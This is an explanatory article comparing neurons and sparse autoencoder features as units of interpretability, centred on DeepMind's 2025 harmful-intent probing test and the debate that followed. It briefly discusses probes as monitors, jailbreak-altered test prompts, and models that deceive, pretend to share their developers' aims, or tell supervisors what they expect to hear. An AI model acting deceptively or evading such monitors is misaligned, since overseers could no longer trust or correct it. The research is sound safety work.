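# Sparse autoencoders or neurons: how interpretability laboratories have chosen their unit of description since 2025

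## Neurons and sparse dictionary features as units of description

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by taking its internal computation apart. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, that computation consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which the model produces for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Nobody can make sense of these lists directly, so a researcher first has to decide what to pick out of them and name. This choice sets the unit of description, which is what an interpretability tool labels, measures and reports on.

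Current work mostly uses two kinds of unit. Neurons are components of the model itself, while dictionary features are units that a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns from the model's activations. Anthropic has invested in learned dictionaries since 2023, and the research organisation Transluce has built its tools on neurons since 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on SAEs until it deprioritised them in March 2025.

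### What a neuron is

A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes one token at a time. Both blocks read from the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs, and add their own output to it.

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, on which researchers do much of this work, use a gated MLP. The block takes a vector x from the residual stream and multiplies it by two learned matrices, W_gate and W_up. Row i of the first matrix yields a number g_i, and row i of the second yields a number u_i. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of neuron i as

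a_i = σ(g_i) · u_i

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time. In Llama 3 it is SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. A strongly negative g_i therefore keeps the neuron's activation near zero for any ordinary value of u_i, while a positive g_i scales u_i without changing its sign. A third matrix, W_down, has one column per neuron. The block's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

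A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. When g_i is large, σ(g_i) is roughly g_i, so the activation is roughly g_i·u_i, which equals ¼[(u_i + g_i)² − (u_i − g_i)²]. Large positive activations come from inputs along the sum of the neuron's two rows, and large negative ones come from inputs along their difference. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one per sign.

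The same vector can be described in endlessly many coordinate systems, so we still need a reason why a single coordinate should mean anything. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) find one by comparing vectors that pass through a nonlinearity with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If you multiply all the word embeddings by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically but the coordinates are completely different. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this. ReLU, the simplest one, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if you rotate the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise, apply ReLU and rotate back, you get (1, −1) again. The axes on which the nonlinearity acts are therefore special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged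 basis.

From here on, "neuron" means one coordinate of the hidden activations a_i. These activations form a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP block's output does not form a privileged basis, since W_down has mixed the neurons together.

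### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons often don't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. To see how typical it was, one of the paper's authors rated neurons and dictionary features without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median dictionary feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The test used one rater and a one-layer model with 512 neurons, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's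 models.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in full. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept has its own direction and those directions are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many such directions. The drawback is interference, because when one concept is present, its vector also points slightly along the directions of others. Interference is low if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

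In a small experiment, researchers trained a network to compress 20 artificial concepts x into a vector of 5 numbers, h = Wx, and to recover them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When all the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the concepts rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five, because the ReLU, together with a negative bias b, cuts small amounts of interference back to zero. If a real MLP stores concepts in this way, each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

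Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far this carries over to real networks. Superposition also can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, and Bricken and colleagues describe a case without it. Four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes contexts. This reasoning, along with failed attempts to train models whose neurons each represent one concept, led the Anthropic team to leave the model unchanged and extract its concepts after training.

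### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE is the tool they used for that. It is a small network that takes a vector of activations x from one place in the model and rebuilds it out of a few items from a large learned set. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google DeepMind paper of 2024, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

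f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The list f(x) has many more entries than x. Each entry is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero and makes the description sparse. The researcher sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity by choosing λ. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by scaling the activations down and the columns up. Papers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token. The loss uses the sum of activations instead because a plain count has no usable gradient. Penalizing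 the sum also lowers the activations of features that should be active, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their variant to remove shrinkage.

Neurons and dictionary features are both defined without reference to meaning. Dictionary features are often readable, but this is an empirical finding, for which Bricken and colleagues supplied early evidence. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. The feature's direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mix of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature.

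A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it reads an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). It therefore approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that an MLP is already a narrow transcoder if you keep only its k strongest neuron activations and set the others to zero.

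Learned dictionaries bring problems of their own:

- Reconstruction error is the part of the original activation that the dictionary's output fails to reproduce. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the output of their 4,096-feature dictionary, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP gave to its predictions. With the largest dictionary it kept 94.5%.
- Feature splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) among 512, three among 4,096 and many more among 16,384.
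- Feature absorption is the failure of a general feature to fire in some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its content.

Splitting can be harmless or even informative. One of the three base64 features fired on strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. Absorption is more troubling. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can encode both facts in its "short" feature and activate one unit instead of two. This lowers the sparsity penalty without harming reconstruction, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, hundreds in all, and their results suggest that changing the size or sparsity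 of the dictionary won't remove it. If a dictionary feature is used to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, its failure to fire is therefore only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

### How a unit gets a text label

Neurons and dictionary features both start out as bare index numbers. The standard way to attach words to them comes from OpenAI's former interpretability team, which in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, go through the procedure:

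1. Run the model on 50,000 passages of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these passages, with the activations marked, to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a third model, the simulator, which predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some evaluation text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

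Most descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored poorly, and scores fell further in deeper layers. The team then searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, whether or not they coincided with a neuron. In that layer, neurons scored 0.147 on average, and the directions the team found scored 0.718. The comparison slightly favours the directions because the search optimised the score itself, but it suggested that the layer contained explainable structure that individual neurons didn't capture.

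Some of the score's known weaknesses bear on the choice of unit. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when one inspects only their strongest activations, so an evaluation based on top passages makes neurons look more interpretable than they are. Correlation can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. In an example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the label "the word stop" would still score well. A label can also predict when a unit fires without describing how the unit affects the model's output. OpenAI's researchers tested this more directly by replacing the real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, but the test was too expensive to run widely.

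Dictionaries also increase the number of units to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that labelling Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, would take tens of millions of descriptions.

### What comes with the model and what someone has to train

Neurons are already part of the model, so they require no extra training. They also introduce no reconstruction error, because their contributions add up exactly to the MLP block's output. The same neurons are present throughout the model's training, whereas a dictionary fitted to one stage may not suit the next. Arora and colleagues also list the extra computation among the drawbacks of dictionaries.

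Researchers who use SAEs or ordinary transcoders have to train one for each layer of each model they study. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features and reports training data of up to billions of tokens. A CLT covers all layers with a single large network. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They acknowledge the resources this requires up front, but argue that clearer circuits justify them over many uses. Although their laboratory is the most committed to dictionaries, they also say that MLP neurons could replace the CLT in their method and still produce useful insights.

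### Who bet on what, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind's retreat from SAEs and Transluce's work on neurons were separate developments. Transluce published its neuron descriptions about five months before DeepMind's decision, and DeepMind's team moved to other research, not to neurons.

- 2023: OpenAI's interpretability team labels the neurons of GPT-2 XL with GPT-4.
- 4 October 2023: Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* and makes the case for SAEs over neurons.
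- 19 April 2024: Google DeepMind's team gives its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them, according to Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*.
- 23 October 2024: Transluce bets on neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, release descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.
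- March 2025: DeepMind's team deprioritises fundamental SAE research "for the moment". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that SAEs had done worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.
- 27 March 2025: Anthropic extends its own bet on dictionaries with the CLTs of *Circuit Tracing*.
- 29 May 2025: Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) makes the method available for popular open-weight models.
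- January 2026: Transluce goes from labelling neurons to tracing circuits, the small sets of connected units behind a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues report that circuits of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE features.
- October 2026: Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, report that many of the features active in the later layers of transcoders closely match single neurons.

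## Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and its decision of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the Google DeepMind team's decision in the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Its main experiment compared SAE features with linear probes for detecting harmful requests.

### Why the team wanted a practical test

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against the right answer. They can measure how accurately and how sparsely the SAE reconstructs activations, but good scores on both don't guarantee that its features match the model's concepts. Feature absorption, for instance, makes a dictionary sparser while leaving gaps in what its features detect. Smith and colleagues saw far more structure in SAE features than chance would produce. But they also observed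 that the features an arbitrary sentence activates on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, don't seem to match crisp explanations perfectly.

One of the smaller experiments in the post illustrates the difficulty. Some features fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often look meaningless. If p_i is the share of tokens on which feature i fires, then the average L0 of a dictionary with M features is

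L0 = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M

A penalty on L0 therefore doesn't distinguish a dictionary whose features are all rare from one in which a few fire constantly and the rest hardly ever. The team added a second penalty that grows with the squares of the p_i, so it falls disproportionately on frequent features. Most of these features disappeared, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. But the team couldn't say whether the new dictionary was better. The frequent features may have been real directions that nobody had interpreted, or the penalty may have split each of them into several rarer features that were just as hard to interpret.

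How much this matters depends on the goal of interpretability. If the goal is to recover the true set of concepts inside a model, the team considered SAEs far from achieving it and wasn't sure that such a set exists. A decent approximation might be enough for the more modest goal of understanding a model well enough to do something useful, such as finding out why it behaves strangely or whether it is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will ever help with problems this large, they should already make it possible to do something that is hard without them.

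The team therefore looked for a downstream task, one that people can state without mentioning interpretability, on which to compare SAEs with well-built alternatives. The team hoped that the SAE would perform best, but would also have considered it a good sign if the SAE had come close using a clearly different method. Even if the SAE failed, the task would provide a benchmark for later SAEs. The team chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts because success is easy to measure, other people care about the problem, and there was reason to think that SAEs might do better than the alternatives.

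### The two kinds of probe

The team worked with Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model from Google whose weights are public. For each prompt it took the residual stream vector x at layer 20, where probes performed most reliably. The simpler of the two methods was a linear probe, which computes a score

s(x) = w · x + b

and treats a high score as a sign of harmful intent. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. A probe of this kind is "dense" because it can use every one of the thousands of entries in x.

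The alternative was a k-sparse probe on the features of an SAE:

s_k(x) = v_1 f_1(x) + … + v_k f_k(x) + c

Here f_1 to f_k are the activations of k chosen features, and the researcher fits only the k weights and the constant c. With k = 1, the probe is a single dictionary feature. For larger k, up to 50, the team tried two ways of choosing the features, which gave similar results. One took the features whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The other used a regression that pushes most weights to zero, then refitted the nonzero weights.

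As a reader pointed out in the comments, a sparse probe starts at a disadvantage. Each SAE feature is a weighted sum of the entries of x, set to zero below a cut-off. Wherever all k features are active, the sparse probe is a linear probe whose weights must be a combination of k fixed directions. Apart from the cut-offs, it can't express anything that the dense probe couldn't. The dense probe also learns directly from the labels, while the SAE learned its features without them. Smith and colleagues therefore didn't expect the sparse probe to outperform the dense probe on data like the training data.

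The researchers did think a probe built from a handful of meaningful features might beat a dense probe out of distribution, on data unlike its training data. A dense probe has enough freedom to pick up spurious correlations, which are patterns that go with harmful prompts in one dataset but not in the next. A probe limited to the concepts that matter most should be less likely to do so.

### Datasets and dictionaries

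The team's training data combined harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set came from other sources, including AdvBench (another set of harmful requests) and a collection of prompts that look toxic but aren't, which chat models often refuse by mistake.

The researchers then made both sets harder by altering prompts. They combined some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In other prompts they kept the harmful text but changed the user's request to something harmless, such as counting the words in the text. A probe that reacts only to violent vocabulary would misclassify these. The training data contained four jailbreaks and two harmless alterations, and the OOD set contained two new ones of each kind. Where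 jailbreaks came in a range of strengths, the team put the weaker ones in training. The label depended only on the user's intent, so a harmful prompt still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked.

In total there were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples.

Each token in a prompt has its own activation vector, so the team also had to choose which activations to give the probe. They tested the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn, and each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Taking the maximum worked slightly better. Anthropic researchers had found that it helped SAE probes much more when detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues suspect that the gain was smaller in Gemma because the relevant information is already concentrated at the end of the user's turn.

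The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection. Those for the chat model had been trained on its activations on general text formatted as user prompts, which included none of the model's own conversations. After disappointing early results, the team worried that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat, so it trained new ones from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones (trained them a little further) on such data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which took less compute, for most of its results.

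The team also tried several variations of the fine-tuning. In one, it first reset some of the features to random values, in case the old features left no room for new ones. In another, it added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data. Neither made a difference distinguishable from noise. The failure is therefore hard to attribute to an obvious mistake in preparing the SAEs, although Smith and colleagues concede that a larger dataset might have revealed differences.

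### Results

The team evaluated the linear probe with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1.

| | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
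| Loss when the probe reads a Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when it reads a fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks and datasets absent from its training data. This surprised the team, which had thought harmful intent was a complex property. The team concluded that developers could use linear probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

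No single SAE feature did as well as the linear probe. The best feature from the original SAEs could not even separate the training examples properly. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap, and in some cases the best fine-tuned feature came close to the probe on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. Combining features in sparse probes helped more, closing most of the gap with five or more features, although the post's summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training set. The sparse probes were also nearly perfect on the validation set, but their performance fell more than the linear probe's on OOD data. The team had predicted that it would fall less.

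Because the linear probe scored 0.999, the experiment could not have shown a sizeable advantage for SAEs, even if they had one on harder problems. It could still have shown a disadvantage, and the SAEs did perform worse than the probe.

The lower two rows of the table help to locate the problem. Here the team fitted an ordinary dense probe to x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, in place of x. Nobody had to select a few features, so sparse selection can't explain the loss. For a fixed set of weights w, the score changes by

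w · x − w · x̂ = w · (x − x̂)

which is the part of the reconstruction error that lies along the probe's direction. SAE training keeps the total error small, but it doesn't protect any particular direction, and one that matters for detecting harm may contribute little to the total. On the validation data, the loss was negligible. On the OOD data, it was 27 times as large for the original SAEs and 16 times as large for the fine-tuned ones. Read as differences in AUROC, the OOD losses mean that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20 or 25, compared with about one in 1,000 when it reads the original activations. The team took this as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. The validation results alone would hardly have revealed it.

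These results concern one property in one layer of one model, and Smith and colleagues say they can't extrapolate with confidence to other out-of-distribution problems. They compared SAE features only with a dense linear probe on the residual stream, though they could have fitted the same k-sparse probes to MLP neurons, as other researchers had done before. The results therefore don't show whether neurons would have done better or worse than SAE features. The linear probe isn't a rival unit of description either, because it finds one direction for a property that the researcher has already chosen and labelled, and leaves the rest of the activation unexplained.

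### The question-mark feature

SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data before the final comparison. In an early version of the experiment, the team checked which SAE features best separated HarmBench from Alpaca. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers went back to the data and saw that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could have scored well by learning that questions are harmless. The team found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and edited the data to remove them.

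Repairing the data also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the flaws and generalised worse. Without the SAE's readable features, the team might never have noticed those flaws. The published comparison uses only the cleaned data, so it somewhat understates what an SAE can contribute to such a project. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the comparison against SAEs.

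This is weaker evidence for SAEs if a simpler method would have found the same flaws. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) identified spurious correlations about as well without an SAE, for example by training a linear probe and reading the passages of ordinary text that activate it most strongly. An SAE can, however, be reused. Because the flaw was in the data rather than the model, a researcher can look for such problems with the SAEs of a small public model before training anything on a larger one.

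### Why the sparse probes may have failed

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise peculiar to the training examples, spurious correlations that hold throughout the dataset but not beyond it, and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Noise can't explain the result, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on validation examples they hadn't trained on. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal.

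The team's original expectation rested on an assumption about the concept itself. It had supposed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have given each of them one feature or a small cluster. Smith and colleagues suggest several ways in which this could have gone wrong:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Then even a perfect SAE, whose features match the model's concepts exactly, would give a sparse probe too little to work with.
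- The combination may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the basic concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the concepts may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with other features.
- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as meaningful ones, which would leave a sparse probe with no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

The team guesses that a mixture of these explanations is right, and its results support some of them. The loss on reconstructed activations suggests that the dictionary lacks some of the signal or represents it badly, and the question-mark feature clearly shows a spurious pattern getting its own feature. However, the team had already removed such patterns from the data, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

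If the explanation is that features are imprecise or missing, researchers haven't yet learned to train SAEs well enough, and further work might help. If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts, an SAE could work as designed and still fail to isolate it. That would limit the method's usefulness, because safety researchers want to detect this kind of thing. The linear probe generalises so well that it would be surprising if harmful intent were a vague notion that depended on the values of whoever writes the labels.

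The researchers also came to doubt the premise of the experiment. They write that they are now "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. The reader who pointed out the sparse probe's disadvantage raised the same doubt, using a hypothetical model whose own concept of harm correlates at 0.98 with the benchmarks' definition. An SAE that found the model's concept would describe the model correctly but could still lose to a probe fitted to the benchmarks' labels. The reader thought it would be more damaging for SAEs if their features failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

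### What the team decided

The team announced that, for the time being, it would do less fundamental research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs themselves, but would keep them as one tool among several. Smith and colleagues state that they are not committing to giving up on SAEs, and that they don't consider them useless or think that nobody should work on them. They still expected SAEs to help with exploratory work on puzzling behaviour. The laboratory later released a second collection of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2.

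The DeepMind team gave up the hope that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. It judged that SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform the field soon and plausibly never would. It also speculated that the field had over-invested in them, since that hope had been the best justification for so large an effort. The harmful-intent experiment tested only SAEs, so the conclusion about transcoders rests on the team's general judgement.

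The team planned to study other topics in the near future, including model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed. It also planned to study model organisms of deception, which are models trained to deceive so that researchers can examine how deception works, and "thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

Smith and colleagues also advise people who continue with SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding out what holds SAEs back on downstream tasks. They mention Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a fairly small change to the training loss seems to have considerably reduced absorption. They would also welcome SAEs that take much less compute to train, even if the quality is somewhat lower. If nobody expects to find the model's true concepts, a rough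 dictionary may do, and the large amount of compute needed up front to train a good one becomes harder to justify. The team could imagine returning to SAE research if it found an important and tractable question, or if others made progress on the main flaws.

The harmful-intent result was only one reason for this decision. Smith and colleagues call it "disheartening but not enough to pivot on". Other groups had reported negative results at about the same time, including in steering and in unlearning, where researchers try to remove knowledge from a model. When sparse autoencoders had succeeded in a clear comparison with other methods, the successes tended to involve narrow problems and easy concepts, such as whether a piece of code is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The team saw promise in a few areas, including auditing models and generating hypotheses about text datasets.

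It argues that although any single failure might only mean that someone chose a task that doesn't suit SAEs, convincing cases in which SAEs beat the alternatives should not have been so hard to find if they were a major advance. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that researchers had been looking in the right places.

### Marks's objection and the replies

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that assumption in an exchange on X, which he copied into the comments under the post. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, had started the exchange by saying he wasn't sure what "fundamental SAE research" covered. McGrath was excited about unsupervised learning, which works without labels and which he considers the only way to learn something new about a model.

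Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that people had originally hoped for more from SAEs, which were supposed to uncover things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely. He still found the first hope promising, but thought it a weaker claim on its own. He said the experiment had tested the other hopes, because a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better.

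Marks disagreed. He wouldn't necessarily expect sparse probes on an SAE's features to generalise much better than dense ones, even if the SAE broke activations down perfectly and completely into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

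The objection is strong, because a failed test counts against SAEs only to the extent that a good SAE would have been more likely to pass it than a bad one, and the DeepMind researchers no longer knew whether an optimal SAE would have passed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later supported the objection. It reports that SAEs with partly random components match fully trained ones on sparse probing, so a probing score may reveal little about how well an SAE has learned. The objection applies less to the drop in performance on reconstructed activations, because that probe was not sparse and an SAE that captured everything in the activations would have caused no drop.

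Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight this one experiment deserved, and that he had also changed his mind because of other failed applications and known defects of SAEs, such as absorption and missing features. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

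Marks counted some of this against SAEs. In his view, poor reconstruction and blurry features are faults of the method, and anyone who hadn't expected them should think less of it. But he draws a different lesson when a simple baseline wins. He argues that someone who uses a linear probe only as a classifier, and never examines the direction it found, isn't doing interpretability. If such a probe is sufficient, the task didn't need interpretability, and the result should lower one's opinion of the whole field rather than of SAEs in particular. On this view, the DeepMind result would be largely irrelevant to the choice between neurons and dictionary features, since it would count equally against both.

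Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the DeepMind post, partly accepted this conclusion. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved away from most mechanistic work. He still thought SAEs were doing poorly for the effort the field had put into them. He extended this criticism to Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, which had come out that day, calling them exciting but far from clear practical value for safety.

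Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads what the features mean and decides which ones a classifier may use. His example was a method called SHIFT. It starts with a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession are correlated in its training data. A researcher then finds the features related to gender and switches them off. This requires no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and Marks knew of only one other technique that could work without them. But he conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies had since proved to work well too. This meant the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder ones.

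The two sides came closer to agreement in the comments under the post. One of the DeepMind researchers described SAEs as a neat unsupervised technique for partly making sense of activations, comparable to a clustering algorithm. He considered such techniques useful for a first look at a model, but said that they often divide things up in inconvenient ways and that a method that learns from labels will probably do better once you have a hypothesis. He liked the work on CLTs because it uses the dictionary as a source of hypotheses, with the understanding that people may have to correct the dictionary by hand. He did not know whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

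Marks agreed with most of this. He said he had always treated SAEs as a form of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He now realised that many others had seen them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He thought it was reasonable for those people to be disappointed.

The remaining disagreement was about where interpretability is worth the effort. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the value came from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the relevant part. For example, a model might have learned to say what it believes is correct, or what it expects its human supervisor to believe. Both produce the same answers as long as the supervisor is right, so a researcher has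 no labelled examples with which to train a linear probe to tell them apart. The harmful-intent experiment, by contrast, had thousands of labelled prompts. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because a developer could spend the effort that interpretability requires on creating the missing data instead.

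## Other tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs might do better when labels are scarce or wrong than they did in the harmful-intent test, because a probe only has to pick out a few features the SAE has already learned. Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the DeepMind post, tested this on 113 classification tasks. Other groups compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering a model or removing knowledge from it.

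### Probing under difficult conditions

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and took the activations at layer 20 for the last token. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

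Like the DeepMind team, they built SAE probes from the k features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to these features. They used k = 16 for readable probes and k = 128 for better performance, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

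With so many dictionaries and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on any given test set by luck. The researchers therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. For a set of methods M, it picks the method m* with the highest AUROC on validation data and reports that method's AUROC on test data:

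Q(M) = test AUROC of m*, where m* has the highest validation AUROC in M

The method that scores best on the validation data is chosen and then scored on the test data. The benefit of having SAEs is the change in that test score when SAE probes are added to the baselines as options. This change can be negative, because an SAE probe may score best on the validation data and then do worse than a baseline on the test data.

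That is what happened under ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit here, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: they cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- Unbalanced classes: they varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
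- Noisy labels: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Shifted data: for eight tasks, they tested the probes on examples of a different kind, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise, even though the quiver approach selected them for up to 40 datasets at a time. For noisy labels, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because flipped labels also corrupt the validation data that the quiver approach relies on. They did the same for shifted data, where the SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

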